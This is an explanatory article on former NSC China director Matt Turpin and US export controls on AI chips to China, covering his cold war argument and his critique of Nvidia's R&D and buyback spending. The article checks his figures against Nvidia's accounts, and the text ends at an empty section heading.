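# Matt Turpin on export controls and US–China competition over AI chips

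## Who is Matt Turpin, and what did he do in government?

Matthew (Matt) Turpin is an American security analyst and retired Army officer who specialises in US policy towards China. In 2018 and 2019 he was director for China at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, while also advising the Secretary of Commerce on China. He argues that the two countries are already in a cold war and that Washington should deny China advanced chips, especially those used to train AI.

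Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it. Turpin served in the administration that began using them on a large scale against China's technology companies, and he now writes about them as a former insider. His job titles are easy to establish, but the public record only partly shows how much of what happened around him was his doing.

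### From the Army to the White House

Turpin came late to the subject of China. In a July 2021 CBS News podcast interview, *China expert Matt Turpin on Beijing's strategic objectives*, he said he "wouldn't necessarily be called a classic China hand". He entered the military academy at West Point from Southern California in 1991, and his graduate degree is in American history. According to his official Hoover Institution biography, *Matthew Turpin*, he served in the Army for over 22 years, including in combat units in the United States, Europe and the Middle East and a period teaching history at West Point.

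In 2010 Turpin had a choice between serving at the Pentagon as a liaison officer for the command that covers the Middle East and becoming a war planner at Pacific Command in Honolulu. He chose Honolulu, which turned him towards Asia, and stayed until 2013 as chief of crisis planning. From that time, he singles out the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011. By his account, Washington and Tokyo had been drifting apart, and working together on the disaster reset the alliance.

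He then went to the Pentagon instead of returning to the regular Army. From 2013 to 2017 he advised the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's two most senior military officers, on China. He also helped the Deputy Secretary of Defense with the Defense Innovation Initiative, a programme on how rivalry between great powers affected the Pentagon and how new technology could help it respond. He told CBS News that officials in those years were losing faith in the idea that helping China grow richer would lead to political freedom, an expectation that had guided the United States for two decades or more. China did grow richer, but political freedom did not follow under Xi Jinping.

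Turpin retired from the Army in the summer of 2017, as a lieutenant colonel according to The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business and politics. He interviewed with Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, while still on his last leave, and started at the Commerce Department in January 2018. Commerce lent him to the NSC at the White House for all but about two weeks at either end of the job, so the two titles in his biography describe the same period of work.

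Turpin joined the administration after it had chosen its direction on China. It had opened its investigation of China's economic practices in August 2017, and in December it published a National Security Strategy built around competition with China and Russia. Turpin traces the change in China policy further back, to Obama officials such as Penny Pritzker, the Commerce Secretary who gave a speech on Chinese conduct in the chip industry days before the 2016 election.

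The Hoover Institution describes Turpin's task as "managing the interagency effort" to develop and carry out policy on China. On the NSC staff, that means getting departments with different interests to agree on a course and keep to it. The Wire China calls him the council's "China chief", which makes the post sound more senior than it was. He was a coordinator, well below the president and the national security adviser, and others have also held the title of China director, including Liza Tobin under both Trump and Biden.

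### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on AI chips. The exporter must first work out whether it needs a licence. It looks up its product on BIS's control list, which describes items by their technical characteristics, to see whether a sale to that country requires one, and then checks the buyer. If the product or the buyer triggers a requirement, the company applies to BIS, which consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy. For some goods the rules set a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials start by assuming they will refuse the licence.

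A company that ships without a required licence risks a penalty. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Bosch, the German engineering company, would pay $36 million for sending about $72 million worth of sensors and car software to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Bosch had shipped the goods from outside the United States, but American rules still applied under the foreign direct product rule. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that this rule covers foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, equipment or software.

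Checking the buyer mainly means consulting the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign companies and bodies to which no one may sell controlled US goods without a licence. BIS can add names quickly because it does not have to ask for public comment first. The list is the main example of an end-user control, which restricts sales to a named buyer or kind of buyer. A country-wide control, by contrast, restricts sales of an item to anyone in a given country.

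Turpin explained why the difference matters in a 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution. The United States used to wait until it found that a Chinese company was giving advanced chips to the military, and then restrict that company. Another front company could take its place almost at once. The controls of October 2022, which the next section covers, applied to the whole country instead.

Two former Commerce officials who disagreed about much else shared his doubts about lists of names. Export Compliance Daily's *US Needs ‘Precision’ Controls, Not ‘Meat Cleaver’ Entity List Approach* (2023) reported their debate before the House committee on China. Christopher Padilla, who served under George W. Bush, argued that listed companies can change their names, move or find partners, but that the list is still very harsh on those it does catch. Nazak Nikakhtar, who served under Trump, said the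 United States could not effectively check who ends up with its goods in China.

Nikakhtar and Padilla disagreed about how much a country-wide control should cover. Nikakhtar wanted to sell China no sensitive technology. Padilla would have withheld the latest three or four generations of chips and allowed sales of older ones, since other countries would willingly supply them. Under country-wide controls, officials don't have to hunt for front companies, but they do have to set a technical threshold and keep revising it. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China (2025) that this was "a fraught process", because the information used to set the threshold kept changing.

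The most disputed export limits today are those on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, which Nvidia and others first built to draw images for video games. Training a model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying huge grids of numbers and adjusting the model slightly each time. AI chips suit this work because they can do many thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few.

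Even so, one chip is not nearly enough for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, its most powerful chip when production began in 2022, can perform roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real use. At that rate, a single H100 would take almost 800 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Ten thousand of them, wired together to share the work and hold a model too big for any one chip's memory, would take about a month. So the number of chips a country can buy matters as well as their quality, and an export control can have an effect even if some chips get through.

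### The measures of 2018 and 2019

The first Trump administration imposed no country-wide ban on AI chips in Turpin's time. Its first measure, in April 2018, punished ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, by cutting it off from its American suppliers. The Obama Commerce Department had put ZTE on the Entity List in 2016 for sending American goods to Iran, and ZTE had come off the list in 2017 after a settlement. Commerce now held that ZTE had broken the settlement's terms, and activated a denial order, which bans exports to a particular offender. According to the legal briefing *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*, the order covered even software patches for phones and networks already in use. The law firm MassPoint noted that government staff had recommended a milder, monetary penalty.

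On 9 May ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Four days later Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get it back into business, writing, "Too many jobs in China lost" (Marketplace, *With ZTE tweet, President Trump is executing a dramatic U-turn*, 2018). The order had nearly put the large Chinese company out of business, but a request from Xi was enough to reverse it, and Commerce lifted it in July (Wilson Sonsini, *ZTE Update*, 2018).

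That August Congress passed two laws. The Export Control Reform Act gave BIS a firm legal basis for export controls and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, called for a review of whether some uncontrolled technologies belonged on the control list. The other, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, dealt with foreign purchases of companies. As Turpin has explained the logic, there is little use in restricting a product's export if a rival can buy the company that makes it.

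The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens such purchases, but its authority had large gaps. Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, a Pentagon study from the month Turpin started work, found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16% of American venture capital deals between 2015 and 2017. CFIUS could review a deal only if it gave a foreign buyer control, which excluded minority stakes and many joint ventures, though either could give the investor access to the technology. The new investment law extended CFIUS's authority to more of these deals. Brown and Singh also criticised export controls because they mostly named finished products and missed young technologies.

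After trade talks with Beijing broke down, BIS next put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, effective 16 May 2019. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, told the South China Morning Post that the White House hawks had won out over the trade negotiators. Fortune (2019) reported that some national security officials, with ZTE in mind, feared Trump would trade the order away.

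The listing was weaker than it looked. According to Miller & Chevalier's *U.S. Adds Huawei and Its Affiliates to the Entity List*, the ban covered foreign-made goods only if their controlled American content exceeded a threshold, generally 25%, so suppliers could keep selling to Huawei from factories abroad. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that the first Huawei controls were "a humbling experience" for the administration. The administration closed much of the gap in 2020, after Turpin had left government, by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making the company's chips without a licence.

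In October 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) targeted Chinese AI companies directly. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 28 names. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* reported that they included the video surveillance companies Hikvision and Dahua, the voice recognition company iFlytek, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The stated ground was their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, not competition over AI. The listed companies now needed a licence to buy American chips, while Chinese companies not on the list could still buy the same chips freely.

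### What Turpin himself did

Little on record ties Turpin by name to any of this, except the choice of companies for the Entity List. He reportedly took part in discussions in 2019 about which Chinese companies to add, a claim that comes from an April 2022 ESPN article about Joe Tsai, who owns the Brooklyn Nets basketball team. An NSC director for China would be expected to join such discussions, and taking part does not mean he made the decision. His biographies give only the year he left, 2019, so he may no longer have been in office when the October list came out.

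Turpin recalls his time in government in general terms. He told CBS News about an effort to join economic policy and national security policy, which Washington had long treated as separate, and he called the Commerce Department critical and underrated. He did not mention ZTE, Huawei or the Entity List. In the interview for the Hoover Institution, he often says "we", as when he describes the decision about where "we" would draw the line on advanced chips. That line dates from October 2022, about three years after he left government, so he must mean the United States and is not claiming to have written the rule.

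Other officials' accounts do not fill the gap either. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, told The Wire China in June 2026 that Biden's chip controls had continued work by Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, "and people around him". Turpin may well have been one of those people, but Estevez did not name him. It is safest to say that Turpin helped run the process behind the measures of 2018 and 2019. His later arguments about chips mostly concern rules made after he left government, so they have to be judged on their merits.

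### Since leaving government

Turpin is now a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. He also writes *China Articles*, a free weekly newsletter that collects and comments on reporting about the Chinese Communist Party. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 179 issues. Government officials and China specialists read it "avidly", according to The Wire China.

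He is also a senior advisor at Palantir Technologies, which sells data analysis and AI software to the US military and other government agencies. American policy on China and AI can affect the company's business, so his role there is relevant when weighing his arguments. His public biographies at Hoover and the Foreign Policy Research Institute, another think tank, both list the position.

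## Why does he want advanced chips kept from China?

Turpin wants advanced chips kept from China because he thinks the United States and China are in a cold war that talks cannot end. He expects technology to do much to decide it, and he thinks chips matter most because so many other technologies depend on them. At least one of his opponents rejects the cold war claim and still accepts some controls, but controls as broad as the ones Turpin wants are harder to justify without that claim.

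### A condition, not a policy

Turpin made the claim in *Yes, This Is a Cold War*, published in The Wire China in November 2021. He was answering the political scientist Joseph Nye, who had just argued against the comparison in The New York Times. Both men took part in a written debate, *Should the US pursue a new Cold War with China?*, held by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in September 2023. It also included Brookings fellow Patricia Kim and the China scholars Jessica Chen Weiss and Eun A Jo.

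Turpin uses "cold war" to mean a condition in which two hostile powers compete in every domain but avoid fighting each other directly. He takes the idea from George Orwell, who wrote in 1945 that atomic weapons would make the countries that had them unconquerable. Neither side can risk a war, so they compete through trade, technology and ideas. Turpin sees the Soviet-American Cold War as just one example. He thinks the useful questions about the present one are how to wage it and how long it will last, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the United States should start it. He calls it the "least bad option" because the alternative he fears is a real war.

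Turpin holds Beijing mainly responsible for the rivalry, though he says both sides bear some responsibility. Americans saw their old hope that trade would liberalise China as friendly, but the Communist Party saw it as infiltration, because the rule of law, an independent civil society and limited government would all weaken its hold on power. Turpin argues that reassurance cannot help, because the party is threatened by the example of people governing themselves without it, above all in Taiwan. In his view, the party has to change the international system to feel safe at home, and it needs a technological advantage to do so. He cites Xi Jinping's first address to the Central Committee, in January 2013, in which Xi called on the party to prepare for a long period of cooperation and conflict with the West.

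To Kim, the same speech sounded more like a call for patience than a plan of attack, because Xi told his comrades that consolidating socialism would take tens of generations, longer than the time from Confucius to the present. She added that China grew rich by trading with the democracies that supposedly threaten it. Weiss and Jo worried that accepting a cold war as inevitable would help cause one.

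Turpin replied that his opponents were confusing a condition with a strategy by taking "cold war" to mean a copy of American policy towards the Soviet Union. That is a fair answer to Nye, who granted that the two countries are in a cold war if the term only means intense competition without fighting. It doesn't answer Weiss and Jo, who used Turpin's own definition and said that it does not fit, or not yet, because the two countries still share too many interests.

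He sounded milder in the live debate that followed, the Brookings Institution's *Should the US Pursue a New Cold War with China?* (2023). He denied that the Soviet rivalry had been zero-sum and said that summits and embassies should continue. He saw China's nuclear arsenal, but not its ideology, as an existential threat to the United States. When the moderator asked the speakers what might prove them wrong, Turpin said he would re-examine everything if China returned to shared leadership and left its citizens areas of life outside the party's control. He said a lot would also need recalculating if the United States stopped maintaining its alliances.

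Weiss complained in the same debate that she had not yet heard what strategy the cold war diagnosis implied, beyond thwarting China everywhere. She had a point. Turpin's definition of a cold war doesn't imply that a country in one should withhold chips, and Nye accepted partial decoupling on security grounds even though he rejected the analogy, so the controls need a separate justification.

### Why chips?

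Turpin's argument is partly military. His written statement for an April 2023 hearing of the Senate subcommittee on intellectual property, *Foreign Competitive Threats to American Innovation and Economic Leadership* (2023), explains how he thinks deterrence works. Potential enemies may have larger forces or be closer to the fighting, so since 1945 the United States has relied on better technology. A component gives neither side an advantage if both can buy it at the same time, so American and allied forces must get each breakthrough first, which requires what he calls "unequal access" to the products of American innovation.

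The rest of his reasons are economic. In his 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution, Turpin described chips as a choke point, because cars, aircraft, consumer electronics and weapons all need them. A smartphone alone contains about 160. By controlling one product, Washington can affect many industries at once. He said Beijing had reached a similar view. Made in China 2025, the industrial plan it published in 2015, put chips at the centre because dependence on American, European and Japanese suppliers looked like a security weakness.

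Turpin thinks economic separation is a result of a cold war, not a precondition, so he rejects the common objection that the US and Chinese economies are too entangled for one. Each side tries to depend less on the other while keeping the other dependent on it, and over the years their ties weaken. He holds that Beijing's own policies have done the most to drive foreign business away. His reasoning also complicates the argument for export controls, because if dependence gives leverage, then selling chips to China creates some, which is close to the case Nvidia makes.

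Kim and Weiss also valued the ties as a restraint on Beijing. Weiss believed, for example, that officials responsible for the economy had kept China from giving Russia more material help in the war in Ukraine. This is a good argument against cutting off trade in general, but a weaker one against a ban on AI chips, which would not affect most of the roughly $700 billion in annual trade that Kim cited.

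### October 2022 and the CoCom precedent

Turpin thinks end-user controls are weak because front companies replace listed ones and because Washington cannot easily track a chip after its sale. In September 2022, discussing chips for Russia's weapons, he said there was "absolutely no way" to detect whether China was passing them to Russia across their 4,300-kilometre border.

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. They required a licence to sell any buyer there an AI chip that reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. That speed limits how well chips can work together to train a model. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, reached both thresholds. BIS also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, which the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*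 treats as the start of a new phase in the contest. For processors, the cutoff was about 14 nanometres, a label for a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Turpin explained that Washington did not restrict older generations because China already had the tools and knowledge to make them.

Turpin saw keeping advanced chips from China as a return to an older practice. The United States restricted chip exports to its rivals from the time chips were invented, and began to relax the rules for China only in the 1990s and early 2000s, as the world's electronics manufacturing moved there. During the Cold War, it coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc with its allies through a committee called CoCom. Turpin said the Biden administration had formed something similar with Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and increasingly with South Korea. The controls depend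 on allies because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need.

The current arrangement is looser than CoCom. CoCom's members kept common lists, and an exception for one member normally needed the consent of all. The current controls are separate national rules that Washington has to negotiate with one government at a time.

CoCom had serious failures too. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sale came to light only years later. Support also weakened when Washington asked for more than its allies thought reasonable. During the Korean War the allies had placed tighter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the tighter limits on China in 1957, and others followed.

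Turpin did not discuss these failures in the interview, though he called it "a difficult and daunting task" to block advanced chips while letting companies do business. A leaky control can still slow a rival down, so the record does not show that such controls are useless. But it suggests that allies will support a narrow list for longer than a broad one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep adding controls.

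A country-wide control also gives chip designers a limit to design around. Nvidia soon produced the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with connections to other chips slowed to just under the limit. BIS replaced the connection-speed test with a new one a year later.

### Takeovers, investment and theft

Turpin doesn't think export controls are enough by themselves. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said they have to work together with the screening of inbound investment, which Congress strengthened in 2018, and with limits on outbound investment, so that American money and expertise don't help build a competitor in China.

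One of the charts he attached to his Senate testimony shows why he cares about inbound investment. Aixtron, a German company, made machines for producing certain semiconductors. In September 2015 a Chinese customer, San'an, cancelled a large order, and Aixtron's share price fell. Eight months later a Chinese investment fund offered to buy the company. The chart traces money and loan guarantees from Chinese state bodies to the bidder, with some passing through San'an's parent group. Turpin calls this deliberate manipulation. The sequence is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone cancelled the order to make Aixtron cheaper. President Obama blocked the deal in December 2016.

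Restrictions on outbound investment were the least developed policy tool. In August 2023 President Biden signed an executive order to restrict some American investment in Chinese technology, which Turpin called a "tentative first step". He said officials had studied the problem for years and enforcement was still about another year away. He wanted Congress to give the rules a firmer legal basis. The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025, and Congress wrote outbound investment screening into law that December.

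Theft gets around all three levers, and it was the main subject of his testimony. Turpin cited a commission that had put American losses from stolen intellectual property at over $300 billion a year, mostly because of China, and calculated that this came to more than $3 trillion over a decade. He argued that prosecuting individual thieves was too slow. He wanted the government to identify the Chinese companies that benefit, block imports made with stolen technology, and impose financial sanctions and export restrictions on those companies. He would also have required American victims to disclose their losses, which many treat as a cost of doing business.

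Much as in his case for country-wide controls, he wants to hold China's government and companies "collectively responsible" rather than look for the one guilty party. He admitted that Beijing would retaliate and that American companies would suffer. He told the senators that the harm exceeds what Americans gain from economic relations with China, but he gave no estimate of the gain in his statement, so the comparison is an assertion.

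### Self-reliance and the flood of legacy chips

A common objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Kim raised a version of this at Brookings when she asked what leverage Washington would have left if China matched it in some technology without Western help. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a House panel that the controls had so far been "futile" because China kept advancing through loopholes, third countries and subsidies (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025).

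Turpin's main answer is that Beijing set out to dominate chips in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 rules. He also argues that a government that believes it is in a cold war will try to become self-reliant whatever Washington sells it. This is convincing about the government's aims, but it applies less to Chinese technology companies, which had been happy to buy foreign chips and now had a strong reason to support domestic suppliers.

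Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in testimony quoted in the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* that China was racing to build a whole domestic supply chain, from chemicals and design software to advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. He still thought the controls had "bought us some time". If he is right, the controls' value depends a good deal on how the United States uses that time. Turpin expected the controls to hold China back in advanced chips at least in the near to medium term. Within weeks of the interview, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well past the 14-nanometre line, although making one such chip is a long way from making enough to train large AI models.

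Turpin expected the controls to have the side effect of pushing China, unable to buy or make the best chips, to invest in legacy chips, the older and cheaper kinds still used in cars, appliances and weapons. He thought subsidised factories would produce far more than the market needed and sell at prices no commercial company could match. Chipmakers depend on sales of older chips to pay for research on new ones, so losing those sales would also hurt the development of advanced chips. The armed forces would be affected too, since a destroyer built in the early 2000s runs on chips of that age. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Stewart (2025) cited *Silicon Triangle*, a 2023 Hoover book, on the use of these chips in advanced weapons.

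In chapter 9 of that book, Turpin and Robert Daly, a China specialist, proposed acting before Chinese chips harmed American companies. Anti-dumping duties, the usual remedy for goods sold abroad too cheaply, generally come after companies have already lost sales and workers. Turpin suggested imposing them early, or using Section 301 of the Trade Act, the law behind the 2018 tariffs on China, to put tariffs on products that contain Chinese chips. He thought the flood of chips was predictable enough to justify this. Such tariffs would be hard to enforce because few chips are imported on their own, and customs officers would have to know who made each of the dozens inside a phone or a car.

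The US government has taken some steps in this direction. The Biden administration doubled the tariff on Chinese chips to 50%, effective January 2025, and opened a Section 301 investigation into legacy chips shortly before leaving office. The Trump administration concluded a year later that China's conduct justified new tariffs, but set their rate at zero until June 2027.

Kilcrease and Gertz, in *Public Comments 301 Investigation on Structural Excess Capacity*, report that Chinese overcapacity has surged in strategic sectors and that China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion at the end of 2025, up 20% in a year. But the surge they describe spans the whole economy, including industries that no chip control covers. Turpin may have been right about the flood, but it is hard to say how much of it the controls caused.

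### AI as one part of the race

Turpin sees the competition as wider than AI. In August 2025 he described it as a struggle over a technology stack, a set of technologies that build on one another to make working products. For the industrial powers of the twentieth century, the stack included fuels, combustion engines, assembly lines and large managed organisations. He argued that countries that mastered the whole stack wrote the rules of the international order, which countries with only parts of it had to follow.

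He calls the new set of batteries, electric motors, power electronics (the components that control large flows of electricity) and software the "Software-Electric Tech Stack". He puts the United States ahead of China in software, behind in batteries and motors, and about even in power electronics. He gave no figures for these rankings and said he was still working out the ideas.

Artificial intelligence, in this scheme, is a kind of software. It can write or calculate by itself, but it needs the other three to move anything in the physical world. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Dmitri Alperovitch (2026) gave a House committee a much more AI-centred account, in which whoever has the best models running on the best infrastructure will probably win. They disagree about how far AI can make up for weakness elsewhere. If AI can soon do most of the work of designing better batteries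 and running the factories, a lead in AI might produce a lead in the other three. Turpin thinks a country has to design and make all the parts, including the ones that American companies gave up as low-value work.

Chip controls can therefore do less than some of their supporters expect. They can help protect the American lead in software, but they do nothing about batteries or motors. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which most high-performance electric motors need. Carmakers in the United States and Europe soon ran short.

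## How does he answer Nvidia's case for selling to China?

Turpin's main answer is that export controls have not left Nvidia short of money. In August 2025 he argued that a company spending far more on buying its own shares than on research could hardly blame the US government for holding back American technology. Nvidia's accounts support his general point, although he got several of the figures wrong. His reply does much less to answer Nvidia's best argument, which is about whose chips the world's AI developers will build on.

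### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit under the limits that BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales anyway, and TechNode (2025) reported that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. The administration let sales resume in July, mostly because Nvidia pleaded for it, according to Semafor's *Nvidia resumes sale of AI chips to China* (2025). Some policy experts told S&P Global that the decision was effectively a swap for Chinese rare earths. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. That month Turpin advised the administration against cutting a deal with Beijing, which he thought would destroy new American efforts to produce rare earths and magnets.

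Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power, to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). The formal rules followed in January. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) lists the conditions: outside reviewers must check the shipments, China may receive at most half the volume sold to American customers, Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough chips, and buyers must promise not to use the chips for military purposes.

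By the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not shipped any, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The full 750,000 would fill 75 clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to do a large training run in about a month. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. In its 17 November forecast, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Two days later, BIS issued a new rule on AI chips.

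### What Nvidia argues

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, says China can manage without American chips. He told CNN in July 2025 that the country already had plenty of computing capacity and that its armed forces would not want to rely on chips Washington could cut off at any time. If he is right, a ban reduces Nvidia's sales without keeping anything important from the Chinese military.

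Huang's stronger argument is about software. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia makes for its own chips, and moving a program to another company's chips takes time and introduces bugs. Huang says about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that as long as they work on Nvidia chips, the models and tools they publish will run best on American hardware, including in third countries. If they cannot get those chips, they will work on improving Huawei's software instead.

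A closed market would also give Huawei customers it might not have won in open competition. Their money and complaints would help it improve. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That October he said it had dropped to zero.

The Trump administration adopted much of Nvidia's argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "You want to sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology (Fortune, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that Huawei would otherwise set the standard in emerging markets. According to a person familiar with the discussions, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), when Trump approved H200 sales to China he had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable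 performance. In November 2026, Castro still argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors.

Turpin was replying to a social media post in which Nvidia wrote that the controls had no effect on China and "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership". The post linked to a letter in The Wall Street Journal, headlined "Nvidia Controls Didn't Arrest China's AI Rise", by Aaron Ginn, who runs an AI data-centre company with close commercial ties to Nvidia. Ginn was objecting to an article by Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin. He had already published an article about Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, in which he called American strategy self-defeating. Z.ai is an awkward case for supporters of the controls because it released a strong open model in July 2025, after BIS had put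 it on the Entity List that January.

### R&D and buybacks

Turpin agreed that nothing should stifle American technology, and asked what Nvidia was doing with its money. He wrote that its spending on research and development (R&D) had fallen from 27.2% of revenue in 2023 to 14.2% in 2024 and would drop to 9.9% in 2025. At the 2023 share, Nvidia would be spending close to $36 billion a year on R&D, roughly the price of a factory for the most advanced chips. By his count, it had instead spent over $89 billion since 2023 buying back its own shares.

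Nvidia's annual reports give these figures, in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Year ended | Revenue | R&D | R&D as share of revenue | Spent on buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | January 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27.2% | 10.0 |
| 2024 | January 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14.2% | 9.5 |
| 2025 | January 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 9.9% | 33.7 |

His percentages are right, but they are for fiscal years that end in January. The 27.2% is therefore mostly from 2022, before that October's controls. He took the 9.9% for a projection, but it was the actual result for a year that had ended almost seven months earlier.

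The larger problem is his description of R&D as "essentially flat-lined". Spending rose by about three-quarters in two years, and fell as a share of revenue only because revenue grew nearly fivefold. His starting point of 27.2% was also unusually high. The share had been under 20% in fiscal 2022, and it jumped the next year because sales stalled while Nvidia kept hiring. To stay at 27.2%, Nvidia would have had to spend almost five times as much on R&D within two years, and it probably could not have found enough good chip designers.

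Turpin's total for Nvidia's share buybacks is too high. He wrote that the company spent $25 billion on its own shares in August 2023 and an even larger sum in August 2024. In those months, Nvidia's board authorised buybacks of $25 billion and then $50 billion, to be made over time. His third figure, $14.4 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2025, is close to what Nvidia spent. The three add up to just over $89 billion, so he seems to have added authorised buybacks to actual spending and counted some of the money twice. He did warn readers that his count was rough.

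Nvidia actually spent about $57 billion on buybacks between February 2023 and April 2025, and about $26 billion on R&D. Turpin's main point still holds, because Nvidia gave its shareholders more than twice what it spent on research.

The gap has since widened. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, NVIDIA returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends. Its operating expenses, of which R&D is only a part, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. In September, the board authorised another $150 billion of buybacks.

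It is less clear that this amounts to neglect. Turpin quoted the usual defence of buybacks, that a company should return money to shareholders if they can earn more with it elsewhere. He found it fantastical that the leading maker of AI chips could have run out of good uses for $89 billion, and he took buybacks as a sign that managers lack confidence in their company's future. Nvidia's results since then make such a lack of confidence hard to believe. It took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, close to its revenue for all of fiscal 2025, and has begun shipping a new generation of chips called Vera Rubin. There is little sign that it was falling behind, though more research might have put it further ahead.

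Turpin also asked why Nvidia had not used some of the money to expand production. Nvidia owns no chip factories, but it can encourage suppliers to build more by committing to buy what they make. His complaint was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now, because these commitments had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by the autumn of 2026, according to secwatch.observer.

### Did the controls cost Nvidia sales?

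Turpin also argued that the controls "don't limit their revenues", because customers want more chips than Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC, can produce. A chip that cannot go to China will go to another customer.

That was not true of the H20. Nvidia already had stock and orders when the ban came, and few customers elsewhere wanted a chip it had weakened for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, a little less than it had expected, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It had expected $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. Turpin wrote after Nvidia had published these losses, and his argument should have allowed for them.

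He was closer to the truth about chips that Nvidia had not yet made. S&P Global reported that when Washington allowed H20 sales again, Nvidia told Chinese customers that supplies were limited and that TSMC had no spare capacity to make more. TSMC had presumably given that capacity to other chips. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) predicted the same problem with the H200, since Chinese buyers would compete with existing customers for a limited supply. It added that Nvidia might then be able to raise prices enough to cover the 25% surcharge. Access to China could therefore be worth a lot to Nvidia even when it cannot make more chips, with American customers paying part of the cost.

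Turpin pointed out that Nvidia's revenue had more than doubled while the government was limiting its sales to China. This proves less than it seems, because Nvidia was still selling weakened chips there, and its revenue from China and Hong Kong roughly tripled, from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025.

The year to October 2026 is a better test, and it supports his argument. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled, although the company sold almost no data-centre chips to China for most of that time. But some of its sales elsewhere probably met Chinese demand. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

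### The Intel comparison

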